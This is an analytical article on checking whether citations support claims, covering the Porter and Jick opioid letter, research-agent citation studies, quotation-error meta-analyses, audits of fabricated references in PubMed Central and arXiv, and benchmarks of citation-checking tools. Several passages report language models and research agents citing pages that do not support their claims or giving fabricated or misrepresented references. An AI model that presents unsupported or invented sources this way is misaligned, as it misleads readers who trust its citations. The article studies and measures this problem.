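A bibliographic record shows that a work was published, but usually little about what it says. Anyone who concludes that a source supports a claim because the citation resolves is assuming that whoever cited the work had read it and reported it correctly. People and language models both sometimes cite works they haven't read or misreport what they say, even when the papers are very well known.

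In January 1980, the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a five-sentence letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick about addiction in hospital patients. Their files covered 39,946 patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. They found four reasonably well-documented cases of addiction in patients with no history of it, and concluded that addiction was rare in such patients. Suppose that four sentences cite this letter:

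| Claim | What the letter contains | Support check |
|---|---|---|
| Porter and Jick found four documented cases of addiction in patients with no history of it | The same finding | Supported |
| Patients who take opioids rarely become addicted | The same conclusion, but only for hospital patients with no history of addiction | Supported only in a weaker form |
| None of the patients became addicted | Four cases, one of them major | Contradicted |
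| Opioids are safe for treating back pain at home | Nothing about back pain or treatment at home | Silent |

An existence check returns "matched" all four times. The claim that opioid patients rarely become addicted is close to what many authors wrote. In 2017, Leung, Macdonald and colleagues examined the letter's 608 citations. Of these, 72.2% used it as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 80.8% did not mention that the letter's patients had been in hospital. They concluded that this citation pattern contributed to the opioid crisis in North America.

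### How a support check works

A support check has to obtain the source's text, find the relevant passage and judge what it implies about the claim. Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSciVerify*, describe a system that does this in five steps:

1. Resolve the reference by its identifier or title, and fetch the abstract.
2. Ask GPT-5.4 whether the abstract supports the claim, contradicts it or gives too little information. Stop if it supports or contradicts the claim.
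3. Otherwise, look for the full text at the cited address, on arXiv, in open-access repositories and finally through a web search.
4. Split the text into chunks of 5,000 tokens and keep the two most similar to the claim.
5. Give these chunks and the abstract to GPT-4, which chooses from the same three verdicts.

To compare a chunk with the claim, the system turns each into an embedding. If **c** is the claim's embedding and **p** the chunk's, their similarity is

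cos(**c**, **p**) = **c** · **p** / (|**c**| |**p**|),

and a chunk must score at least 0.5. The score reflects subject matter more than agreement. A passage reporting that a drug works may score about the same as one reporting that it doesn't, which is why a model still has to read the passage. Keeping two chunks loses little of a 7,000-word article, but it could easily miss the relevant page of a 300-page report.

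The judge's instructions also matter. *Tracing the Cascade* (2026) includes a set for biomedical claims. The judge must use only the supplied evidence, because a claim the model learned in training may be true even though the cited source does not support it. The verdict is "unverifiable" if the evidence does not address the claim, and "refuted" if it contradicts any part of it. A sentence that correctly gives Porter and Jick's 11,882 patients but reports no addiction would therefore fail as a whole.

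None of the three verdicts clearly fits a claim that is stronger than its source. A lenient judge might pass "patients who take opioids rarely become addicted" because the wording is close to the letter's conclusion. A checker needs either a fourth verdict or an instruction to compare the claim's population and strength of wording with the source's.

### When only the abstract is available

Sadeghi and colleagues tried to retrieve 412 cited papers and obtained abstracts for 95% of them and full texts for 81%. *Affinage* (2026), which describes a system for summarising research on individual genes, reports finding full texts for only about 46% of the cited papers, largely because of paywalls. The system's developers relied on three open-access services, whereas Sadeghi and colleagues also searched the web.

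Authors often cite a paper for a detail that its abstract omits. *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism* (2026) tests how well search systems find the papers cited for claims about *Dictyostelium*, a slime mould. One claim concerned sensitivity to DIF, a chemical signal. The cited article ranked 54th when the system searched only abstracts, and first when it also searched full texts, because the evidence was in the body. Among all claims whose evidence was missing from the abstract, adding full texts improved the ranking for 46.6% and worsened it for 8.0%.

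If an abstract doesn't mention a claim, that is weak evidence that the paper doesn't mention it either. A checker that can access only the abstract should say so and report the claim as unresolved. If it can't access any of the text, it should report the claim as "not checked".

Models can be too cautious or too confident when judging whether a source supports a claim. Sadeghi and colleagues tested several models on 565 claims paired with abstracts from SciTance, a dataset built from sentences in which researchers cite other papers. GPT-5.4 answered "not enough information" for 33% of the claims that the abstract supported, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked as supported 34% of the claims that the abstract did not settle. GPT-4, the oldest model, was the most even, correctly judging 81% of the supported claims, 86% of the contradicted ones and 74% of the unsettled ones.

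On a separate test set of 91 claims, the five-step system gave the correct verdict for 86.7%, compared with 82.2% for GPT-4 given only abstracts. The difference is about four claims, so it is only weak evidence that the five-step design helps. The dataset's creators also made the contradicted claims by having GPT-3.5 negate real sentences, and a blunt negation is probably easier to spot than an honest misreading.

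In the *Affinage* test, reading full texts yielded 16% more findings than reading abstracts but used about 15 times as many tokens at the reading stage, and a model that compared the finished summaries rated the two versions about equal. However, a cited claim may depend entirely on a detail that a summary could omit. This favours reading the full text only when the abstract does not settle whether the source supports the claim, as Sadeghi and colleagues did for a third of their claims.

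### Research agents: working links, unsupported sentences

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models as research agents. Each agent searched the web and wrote reports with links beside its claims. A program then fetched the cited pages, and a model judged whether each page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim beside the link. The table shows the most and least accurate model from each of the three commercial developers.

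| Model | Links that worked | Pages on topic | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |

Links from all 11 commercial models worked at least 94% of the time, but the models' scores for support, which Onweller and colleagues call factual accuracy, ranged from 39% to 77%. A reader who clicked a link would nearly always reach a real page, usually on the right subject, and might reasonably check no further.

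A claim failed if the page contradicted it, did not mention it or left the judge uncertain, so the low scores do not mean that 23–61% of the claims were false. The program also applied a link at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, although the link may have been a citation for only some of them. And because the program scored each link separately, a sentence that combined facts from two pages could fail against both.

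Onweller and colleagues adjusted the judge after people had reviewed 50–100 of its verdicts, but they don't report how often the two agreed. Errors by the judge could greatly distort the scores. For example, a judge that recognised only 62% of supported claims, as GPT-5.4 did when given SciTance abstracts, would score a perfect report at 62%. The number of reports is also unclear. The paper describes 130 queries, but success rates such as 93.3% and 16.7% are impossible with 130 and would fit 30.

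Some of the queries came from DeepResearch Bench, which has its own method of scoring citations. Rao and colleagues cite its scores of 78% for OpenAI Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. These older systems are unlikely to have cited so much more accurately than the models of 2026, so differences in scoring probably explain much of the gap.

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the agents could make. GPT-5.4's support score fell from 79% with two calls to 46% with ten and 17% with 150. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell less, from 80% to 58%. Scores for links and topics stayed high throughout. The researchers suggest that the models mix up facts when they have too many pages to combine. Longer searches may also have led to more specific claims, which are harder to support. The samples may have been small, since Claude's ten-call scores, 92.3%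 for links and 74.4% for support, could both come from as few as 39 citations.

*MagTrace* (2026) asked a model about the magnetic order of materials and compared its answers with the abstracts of the papers the model cited. The results are easier to interpret because the study separates abstracts that contradict an answer from those that do not address it.

| How the model worked | Citations with an abstract | Contradicted by the abstract |
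|---|---|---|
| From memory | 122 | 17% |
| With a single search | 1,274 | 5% |
| As a full research agent | 550 | 7% |

With either kind of search, most abstracts supported the claim, and most of the rest did not address it. Searching therefore reduced contradictions as well as invented papers, at least in this field.

The evidence on medical answers is similar but less detailed. *SourceCheckup* tested whether cited sources supported the individual statements in models' medical answers. *When fluency outpaces provenance* reports that *SourceCheckup* found valid links did not guarantee fully supported answers, even from models that retrieved their sources. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 did at least as well as senior trainees on a 2024 orthopaedics exam, but a third of its references were fabricated or misrepresented. Some of these references accompanied correct answers, so a correct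 answer does not mean its reference is sound.

### How often people misquote their sources

Medical researchers were measuring this problem decades before chatbots existed. They call it quotation error, although it covers paraphrases as well as direct quotations. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that had checked about 32,000 quotations dating from 1984 to 2022. It estimates that 16.9% were wrong (95% confidence interval 14.1–20.0%) and 8.0% were seriously wrong. One serious error was a claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome that cited sources which never mentioned the condition. A minor error gave "42 patients" where the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

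The rate did not improve over time. An earlier review, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), reported a higher rate of 25.4% because it counted differently. Many studies report how many references they checked, not how many times the articles quoted them. For the 2025 review, Baethge and Jergas estimated the number of quotations in such studies, which lowers the rate. The same adjustment lowers the 2015 figure to 17.0%.

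Human raters do not always agree on what counts as an error. Seven of the studies measured agreement with kappa,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two raters agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. The average was 0.73. If each rater marks 17% of quotations as wrong, that corresponds to agreement on about 92% of them and disagreement on the other 8%, nearly half as many as the errors themselves.

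There is less evidence on how well models agree with experts on whether a source supports a claim. The most direct evidence is from SciTance, where models matched the dataset's labels on roughly 74–87% of the test claims. *ChatGPT Versus DeepSeek for Breast Cancer Information Retrieval* reports kappas of 0.84 and 0.94 among experts and 0.60–0.80 between models and the experts' majority view, but these measure agreement on whether a source is reliable, which can be judged without comparing it with any particular claim.

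The human error rate of 17% can't be compared directly with the 23% for the best agent that Onweller and colleagues tested, so the lower figure doesn't show that people cite more accurately. The human figure comes from medical publications and raters who could distinguish minor errors from serious ones, while the agents answered general questions and a model judged them pass or fail. Nobody seems to have run the same support check on both human-written and generated text.

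### False assurance or a useful first stage

*Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* quotes a warning from Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of the journal that printed Porter and Jick's letter, that reference numbers may be "no more than the trappings of credibility". Checking only that a source exists can make a citation look more credible than it is, because readers may take the
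 check as approval of the claim. Tay argues that specialised academic search tools now almost never invent references, and that the harder remaining problem is real papers cited for claims they do not support.

An existence check can miss most faulty citations. If 1% of a document's references are invented and 17% of the real ones are misquoted, even a perfect existence check would catch only about 6% of the faulty citations.

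On the other hand, a support check cannot begin until the reference has been matched to a paper. If the checker matches it to the wrong one, the judge will compare the claim with that paper and probably report that the paper doesn't address it. Looking up a record is also far less work than having a model read an article, so it makes sense to remove invented references first. When the model in *MagTrace* worked from memory, 25% of its answers with a citation that could be looked up had no cited title that led to a paper, so there would have been nothing to check their claims against.

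Checking that a source exists is a good first step when a check that it supports the claim follows. But many tools stop after the first step, and a label such as "verified" beside a sentence may lead readers to think that someone has checked the sentence too. "Reference found, claim not checked" would be a more accurate label.

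## False alarms, and how audits correct for them

A checker can also flag a reference that is real and correct. An editor who looks up one flagged reference will usually notice the error, but an audit of thousands of references may count the false alarms as fabrications. İlter's audit of 50 survey papers on language models initially counted many false alarms this way, and İlter later corrected it.

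### From 17% to 0.14%

In the first version of the audit, from January 2026, İlter extracted 5,514 citations from PDFs of the 50 papers and reported that 939 of them (17.0%) could not be resolved. İlter called these "phantoms", took them as a sign that invented references were endemic, and argued that the true share was probably even higher. A reader then asked how the 17.0% fitted with the paper's own breakdown, which attributed 78.5% of the phantoms to parsing failures.

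This question led İlter to re-examine the data. The second version, from November 2026, reads the references from the authors' LaTeX files and replaces the first. It finds 13 fabrications among 9,012 checkable references, or 0.14%. It also traces what the 939 phantoms were:

| What the source files showed | Phantoms |
|---|---|
| A reference that resolved to the cited work | 652 |
| A reference with a faulty identifier, grey literature, or a reference the program could not check | 42 |
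| A reference that needed a review by hand | 37 |
| No corresponding reference | 208 |

None of the 939 turned out to be a fabrication.

One fault was in the pattern that the program used to find DOIs. It accepted any run of letters, digits, dots, colons and slashes after the DOI's prefix, so it could run past the end of a DOI when PDF text extraction had removed the space that followed. In one case, the program looked up 10.1145/3544548.3581340 with the next word, "URLhttps", attached, and labelled the DOI a hallucination when the lookup failed. Of the 154 phantoms with supposedly broken links, 116 had extra text attached in this way. Another 33 had a DOI that was cut short, such as "10.48550/ar", which is only the start of an arXiv DOI.

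Lost spaces also damaged titles. Search engines match words, and no index contains the word "Sequencecaptureusing". The first version had classified most of the phantoms, 737 of them, as syntax errors. When İlter read the same references from the source files, 518 of these resolved to the cited work.

The 208 apparent citations with no corresponding reference were probably pieces of tables, captions and broken lines that the program had mistaken for citations, so no database could have matched them.

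The last fault hid real fabrications instead of raising false alarms. The program extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers. Those 16 papers contain 3,079 references, a third of the total, and nine of the 13 fabrications. The other four fabrications were in a paper that the program did read, but İlter could not match them to any extracted citations, so the program may not have extracted them. All 939 flags raised by the first version were false, and it missed all 13 fabrications that İlter later found.

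İlter also withdrew the claim that the phantom rate had not changed over 16 months, which the first version called an "equilibrium of decay". The papers spanned only four and a half months.

The automated check was still unreliable when it read the source files. The first pass of the new audit flagged 49 references as possible fabrications because it could not find them or their identifiers led to other works. Only five of the 49 were fabrications, a precision of 10%. The pass missed another eight of the 13 fabrications, for a recall of 38%, because their titles were close enough to those of real works to count as partial matches. Flagging partial matches as well would have caught all 13, but it would have raised the number of flags to 326 and lowered the precision to 4%. Most of the 326 were real works. Some had changed their titles since the author cited them, 19 were missing from the indexes,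 and 79 were blog posts, theses, technical reports and similar items that the program had failed to recognise as grey literature.

The 0.14% rate is also less certain than İlter's 95% confidence interval of 0.08–0.25% suggests. The formula treats references as independent, but 11 of the 13 fabrications came from two papers. A different set of 50 surveys could easily have included neither of these papers, or four like them. The rate could also be too low, because the first pass did not compare authors and would have accepted a real title with invented authors.

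### What sets off a false alarm

Stringhini and Blackburn give a similar breakdown for Hallucinator, which reads PDFs. They ran it on 50 NeurIPS papers in which GPTZero had already found invented references. It extracted 2,649 references and flagged 172, of which 103 matched no record and 69 matched a title but not its authors. Stringhini and Blackburn then checked the flags by hand:

| What the flag turned out to be | Flags | Typical causes |
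|---|---|---|
| Invented reference | 107 | |
| Parsing error | 32 | Hyphens at line breaks, an author's name in the title, a journal's name in the title |
| Author mismatch | 23 | Editors listed instead of chapter authors, a company listed instead of its staff, an empty author list in Crossref |
| Missing from every source | 10 | Old papers, links to datasets |

The precision was 62%. Parsing errors caused about half of the 65 false alarms. Missing records caused only 15%, so adding more databases could have prevented at most ten.

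The author mismatches show that a citation and a record can disagree even when both are correct. Four of the 23 came from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and two from DeepSeek's report on its model, because some sources credit such reports to the company and others to a long list of people. Another eight came from Crossref records with no authors, which Hallucinator could treat as missing information instead of a contradiction. Stringhini and Blackburn were fixing this problem when they wrote the paper.

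The 65 false alarms were about 2.6% of the real references. That rate is tolerable when about 4% of references are invented, as in these papers, which were chosen because they contain invented references. If only 0.14% were invented, as in İlter's surveys, only about 5% of the references flagged by a checker with the same false-positive rate would be invented, even if it caught every invented one. Across 111 million references, it would raise nearly 3 million false alarms, too many to check by hand. The two largest audits of published references handle this problem differently.

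### Subtracting the old error rate

The first approach is to accept that some flags will be false and estimate how many. Even before ChatGPT existed, a title-matching program failed to match some references, and language models can't have invented those. If 0.2% of references went unmatched in 2022 and 0.6% do now, the extra 0.4% is an estimate of the share that language models invented. Zhao, Yin and colleagues apply this idea to 111 million references in papers from 2020 onwards.

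The details are in a supplement. Zhao, Wang and colleagues, in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, describe these steps:

1. Extract each reference's title, and exclude the 18.2% of references that have none.
2. Search a combined copy of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex for the 20 most similar titles. Accept one if it differs by at most three edits, if the longer title begins or ends with the shorter, or if the insertions and deletions needed come to at most 10% of the two titles' combined length.
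3. Have GPT-4o-mini remove unmatched entries that do not cite academic works and extract the remaining titles again. Then repeat the search.
4. Search Google Scholar for whatever is left. Accept a reference if there is a record for the paper itself, a citation-only entry with at least three citations, or at least three records containing the exact title.
5. Compare the share of references still unmatched in each month with the share in November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release.

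For the last step, the team fit a regression. Let *U* be 1 if reference *i*, to a work in venue *j*, is unmatched in month *t*, and 0 if it is matched. Then

*U*ᵢⱼₜ = *α* + *ε*ₜ + *γ*ⱼ + *η*ᵢⱼₜ,

where *γ*ⱼ is a constant for each cited venue, *η* is random error, and *ε*ₜ is the rise in the unmatched rate since November 2022. The venue constants stop the estimate from rising just because authors cite more works from a journal that the databases have always covered badly. Multiplying *ε*ₜ by the number of references in a month gives the estimated number of invented ones. The results for August 2025 were:

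| Collection | Main fields | Share invented | Number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computer science | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Biomedical journals | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The first three collections hold preprints, and PubMed Central holds mostly peer-reviewed papers. SSRN has by far the highest rate but contributes little to the total, while PubMed Central accounts for nearly two-thirds of it. Zhao and colleagues analysed only a random tenth of the PubMed Central papers, so they must have scaled up the PubMed Central figure.

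The estimate of 146,932 invented references in 2025 is also partly a forecast. The team fitted an exponential curve to the monthly numbers and used it to project the last months of the year. Even if the numbers had stayed at August's level from September to December, those four months would have added about 51,000, over a third of the total.

The rise in the unmatched rate also shows how likely an unmatched reference is to be invented. If *u*₀ is the old unmatched rate, the share of today's unmatched references that language models invented is

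*p* = *ε* / (*ε* + *u*₀).

With rates of 0.2% before and 0.6% now, *p* is two-thirds, meaning that about two in three unmatched references are invented. An editor can't tell from this figure alone whether a particular unmatched reference is one of them.

### Whether the old error rate stayed the same

The subtraction is valid only if ordinary failures are as common now as they were in 2022. They may not be, because databases take time to add new works. Databases have had years to add the works cited in a 2020 paper, but a paper from August 2025 may cite work that was only weeks old. Ordinary failures could therefore rise towards the end of the period even if language models had no effect. Searching Google Scholar should find many of these recent works, but probably not all.

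Coverage may also have worsened for particular venues. OpenAlex includes a smaller share of recent articles than of older ones in leading Chinese journals, and a constant correction for each journal cannot account for this decline. For PubMed Central, Zhao and colleagues excluded references to any venue that appeared fewer than ten times before 2023. This filter removes many non-English journals that the databases miss, but it also removes any fabricated reference that names an invented journal.

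Even a small rise in the rate of ordinary failures would produce many false alarms. The PubMed Central figures imply about 3 million references in August 2025, so a rise of 0.05 percentage points since 2022 would mean that about 1,500 of the 8,140 supposedly invented references were false alarms.

Ordinary failures may instead have become rarer, for example because authors use software that corrects typing errors. The subtraction would then remove too much and make the estimate too low. The lenient matching rules also lower the estimate. A citation that replaced "vector" with "component" in the title on independent vector analysis would count as matched, and a reference with a real title and invented authors always does.

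The best test of the assumption is a manual check. Eight students searched the internet, without language models, for 100 unmatched references per collection from the third quarter of 2025. In all four collections, the method's predicted value of *p* fell within the 95% confidence interval for the share that the students judged non-existent. This is good evidence against a large drift. With a predicted share of two-thirds, for instance, a doubling of ordinary failures would have cut the true share to one-third, a difference that the check would have detected. A rise of a quarter would have cut it only to 58%, which a sample of 100 can't reliably distinguish from 67%. The students could also have judged some real but obscure works to be non-existent.

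Zhao and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. SSRN had recently taken in many papers from other fields, but the rise there remained when they kept only social science papers. Different matching thresholds also gave similar trends. On arXiv, the estimated rates were higher in subfields where a detector found more AI-written abstracts (*r* = 0.44), as one would expect if language models were the main cause.

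### Starting from identifiers that lead elsewhere

Topaz, Roguin and colleagues published the other large audit as a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026. beSpacific's *Fabricated citations* reprints much of the letter. The team started with references whose identifier leads to a different work, rather than references that match nothing. Each flag therefore began with a contradiction between two records, which is stronger evidence than a failed search.

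They took 2,471,758 papers added to PubMed Central's open-access collection between January 2023 and 18 February 2026, with 125.6 million references. Their system then worked like this:

1. Keep the 97.1 million references with a PMID, the identifier that PubMed gives each article.
2. Retrieve the record for each identifier and compare it with the reference. Flag those that differ.
3. Remove parsing errors by looking for known patterns.
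4. Have Claude 3.5 Haiku separate likely fabrications from harmless differences, such as an informally shortened title.
5. Search for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. A title found in none of them counts as a fabricated reference, and a real title with the wrong identifier counts as a reference error.

The system found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The rate rose steeply:

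| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | About 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 51.3 (fourth quarter) |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 56.9 |

News reports often say that fabrication increased twelvefold, which is the increase shown in the last column. The share of papers affected rose about tenfold. The two figures differ because affected papers came to contain slightly more fabricated references each.

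Three reviewers checked 500 entries without seeing the system's verdicts, and the team calculated a precision of 91%. If that holds for the whole audit, about 360 of the 4,046 flagged references are false alarms, or roughly one for every 270,000 references checked. Hallucinator raised one false alarm for about every 39 real references.

The reviewers did not always agree. Their kappa was 0.71, which the letter describes as agreement in about seven of every ten cases. But kappa discounts chance agreement, so they probably agreed more often. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) quotes a more serious criticism from Ella Flemyng, head of editorial policy and research integrity at Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. She called the findings serious but said the letter lacks "considerable details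 about the methods". She said confidence in the results depends on how the team designed and tested the AI system and how it corrected errors.

The validation did not measure recall. Practical Neurology lists this and the exclusion of references without a PMID among the limitations that Topaz and colleagues acknowledge.

### What references without identifiers would add

Excluding references without a PMID is probably the audit's largest source of error. It removed 28.5 million references, or 23%. According to the letter, most of them cite websites, books and grey literature. But a paper that doesn't exist has no PMID of its own, so an invented reference should also be excluded unless it has another paper's PMID attached.

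A reader commenting on the Retraction Watch article suggests how this happens. Few journals ask authors for PMIDs, so publishers or PubMed Central probably add most of them with matching software, which sometimes attaches a real paper's PMID to an invented reference. The commenter gives no measurements, but the explanation is plausible. If it is correct, the audit found only invented references that resembled a real paper closely enough for the software to match them.

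The audit excluded 28.5 million references, which could easily contain more fabrications than it reported. If only 0.1% of them were invented, they would add 28,500 fabrications, seven times the published total.

Both audits cover PubMed Central's open-access papers, so their results can be roughly checked against each other. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented references there in August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found in over three years. As a share of references, Zhao and colleagues' rate for August is about 20 times Topaz and colleagues' rate for the following winter, even though the latter was still rising.

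Errors in the baseline are unlikely to explain such a gap, given the students' manual check, but references without identifiers could explain it. If about 1% of those references were invented in August 2025, the two results would roughly agree. The simplest way to find out would be to check a random sample of the excluded references, which nobody seems to have done.

Neither audit's figure should therefore be used alone as the rate of fabrication in biomedical papers. Topaz and colleagues give a well-supported minimum, and each of their cases is a specific reference that an editor can look up. Zhao and colleagues give a better idea of the total, but their estimate depends on a baseline and, for the annual figure, on a forecast.

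The audits agree much better on the trend. Both found the sharpest increase from mid-2024, although Topaz and colleagues' audit started from PMIDs and the other relied on titles. Neither a change in how databases handle titles nor looser PMID matching by publishers would by itself explain the rise in both audits.

Badalova and Mayr, who compare the two audits, point out that neither proves that a language model invented any particular reference. Topaz and colleagues mention deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts) as other possible sources of fabricated references. CIDRAP reports in *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) that the same two authors appeared on 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025, which together contained 15 fabricated references on subjects such as gene-editing diagnostics and nanovaccines.

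İlter's 0.14% for arXiv is also lower than Zhao and colleagues' 0.39%. The difference may mean little, since 50 papers are a small sample and İlter looked only at surveys of language models.

### How the references are spread, and how many survive review

In Topaz and colleagues' audit, 2,564 of the 2,810 affected papers had one or two invented references, and 246 had three or more. Among the worst was a 2025 paper on urinary surgery, in which 18 of the 30 references that the team could check did not exist. Review articles had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other types. The letter's figures don't show whether reviews have longer reference lists, which would give them more chances to include a fabricated reference.

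Zhao and colleagues found a similar spread. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Rates were highest in computer science and the social sciences, and among small teams and authors with few earlier publications.

Conference organisers also find invented references before publication. Stringhini and Blackburn confirmed them in 8 of 408 submissions to ACSAC 2025, a computer security conference, and in 11 of 298 submissions to one round of ICWSM 2026, which covers social media research. One of the ICWSM references was so plausible that the researcher it named, another programme chair, had to check their own publication list. USENIX Security 2026 rejected 21 of the 1,181 valid submissions in its first round for invented references. These rates of about 2–4%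 are shares of submissions with at least one invented reference, so they are not comparable with the table for the four collections, which gives shares of references.

Ordinary screening stops only some invented references. By August 2025, an estimated 2.2% of references in submissions that arXiv's moderators rejected were invented, well above the rate in accepted papers. But moderators don't systematically check reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of invented references still get through. When the organisers of ACL 2026 checked the final versions of papers that reviewers had accepted, they found citations to non-existent works in more than 100 of them.

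Journals also catch few of the invented references in preprints. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in PubMed Central. They estimate that 85% of the invented references remained after peer review and editing.

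## Measured accuracy of citation checkers

A journal or conference could catch more invented references by running a checker on every submission. Whether this is practical depends on the checker's recall and on how many real references it flags. Published results for both vary widely, partly because the tests use different references and define faulty references differently.

### Five tools on 104 references

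Badalova and Mayr published the most direct comparison in July 2026. They checked 104 references from three documents by hand, judged 33 problematic and 71 sound, and ran five tools on the same references. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| Tool | Problematic: caught | Problematic: missed | Sound: flagged | Sound: accepted | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
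| RefChecker | 32 | 1 | 36 | 35 | 97% | 51% | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 2 | 34 | 37 | 94% | 48% | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 4 | 28 | 43 | 88% | 39% | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 9 | 53 | 18 | 73% | 75% | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 15 | 20 | 51 | 55% | 28% | 47% |

Flagging all 104 references would have given a precision of 32%, so HalRef's flags were uninformative here. But HalRef is designed for either a PDF in ACL conference format or a ready-made bibliography file, so the result may reflect unsuitable input more than poor matching.

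The other four tools look very different, but a flag from any of them only about doubled the odds that a reference was faulty. A flag multiplies these odds by the recall divided by the false-positive rate, and this ratio is between 1.9 and 2.2 for all four tools. RefChecker flags references more readily than HalluCiteChecker, but its flags are about as informative.

The sample is too small to rank the tools. Twenty-six of the 33 problematic references came from a single document, and the 95% confidence interval for CheckIfExist's false-positive rate runs from about 37% to 59%. The tools also received different inputs, because some accept only PDFs and others accept plain text or bibliography files.

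The label "problematic" covers wrong titles, mismatched authors, DOIs that don't resolve, inconsistencies in publication status and references that nobody could verify. The recall figures therefore don't measure how well the tools catch fabricated references.

Hallucinator's false-positive rate was 39% on the three documents in this comparison, about 15 times the 2.6% its developers found on 50 NeurIPS papers. Its databases and its rules for reading references suit machine-learning papers, but they may have suited these three documents much less. Neither rate is a reliable estimate for a different kind of document.

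### CiteAudit's two test sets

Shi and colleagues tested their own system, CiteAudit, on far more references. Their generated set has 3,586 real references and 2,500 fakes, which they made by altering real references. Of the fakes, 1,000 have a wrong title, 1,000 have wrong authors and 500 have another wrong detail, such as the venue or DOI. Their real-world set has 2,889 real references and 467 faulty ones from actual papers. The table shows the results from the May 2026 version of their paper.

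| System | Recall: generated | Recall: real-world | False-positive rate: generated | False-positive rate: real-world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 100% | 100% | 4.7% | 3.5% |
| GPTZero | 72.4% | 72.4% | 17.4% | 47.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 75.2% | 14.2% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.4% | 78.4% | 0% | 47.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 74.7% | 93.8% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 50.6% | 49.8% | 38.2% | 38.2% |
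| Mixtral 8x7B | 67.0% | 20.3% | 26.2% | 26.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.5% | 17.8% | 10.6% | 10.6% |

Shi and colleagues argue that their generated fakes capture the essential characteristics of natural errors because the systems behave consistently across the two sets. GPTZero's recall fits this claim, at 72.4% on both sets, but the recall of Mixtral and Llama fell by more than half.

The results for real references are harder to explain. GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 real references in the generated set, but 1,379 of the 2,889 in the real-world set. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 94% of them in the generated set and 26% in the real-world set. The references themselves, their formatting or the way the models ran must have differed between the two tests, because the quality of the fakes can't explain a change in results on unaltered references. The paper's text also contradicts its table by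 stating that Claude recognised real references well in the generated set.

Other results agree too closely. For Gemini, Qwen, Mixtral and Llama, the share of real references each model flagged differed by no more than 0.04 percentage points between the two sets. Chance alone would normally produce a difference of about one percentage point between two independent samples of this size. One such match would be unremarkable, but four are a reason to recheck the counts.

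Direct evidence also shows that real-world and generated fakes differ. In *CiteAnchor*, Tong, Nie and Zhang (2026) tried to trace the faulty references in the real-world set to the works behind them, and kept 423 after review. They could not identify a unique source for 171 (40%). Another 185 (44%) were correct except for the authors, and only eight (2%) were correct except for the title. In the generated set, 40% of the fakes are wrong only in the title. Being good at spotting altered titles would therefore help a checker a lot on the generated set but hardly at all on real-world errors.

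### One pipeline, several scores

CiteAudit's scores have changed. In March 2026, The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* reported that CiteAudit had caught all 467 faulty references in the real-world set and wrongly flagged 100 real ones. The May version of the paper has the same counts in its main table, which imply a precision of 82.3%. Another table gives 86.1% for the same full system. By October, the published figures that Tong and colleagues cite were 444 faulty references caught and 149 real ones wrongly flagged, a recall of 95.1% and a false-positive rate of 5.2%. The October figures come from a version that runs on Gemini 3 Flash, while the earlier ones used a Qwen model.

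Tong and colleagues then ran CiteAudit's released pipeline on the same references with two other models, and compared it with their own system, CiteAnchor.

| System | Model | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit, as published | Gemini 3 Flash | 95.1% | 5.2% | 74.9% |
| CiteAudit, rerun | GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.3% | 4.2% | 75.1% |
| CiteAudit, rerun | OpenResearcher-30B | 47.5% | 13.1% | 36.9% |
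| CiteAnchor | GPT-5.6 Luna | 80.9% | 1.9% | 87.5% |
| CiteAnchor | OpenResearcher-30B | 82.2% | 4.4% | 75.0% |
| No system, model alone | GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.7% | 1.9% | 69.0% |

CiteAudit caught 95%, 77% or 48% of the faulty references, depending on which model it used. The reruns may understate what it can do with these models, since they kept prompts that its developers had written for a different model. Even so, a recall figure for CiteAudit means little unless the model is named.

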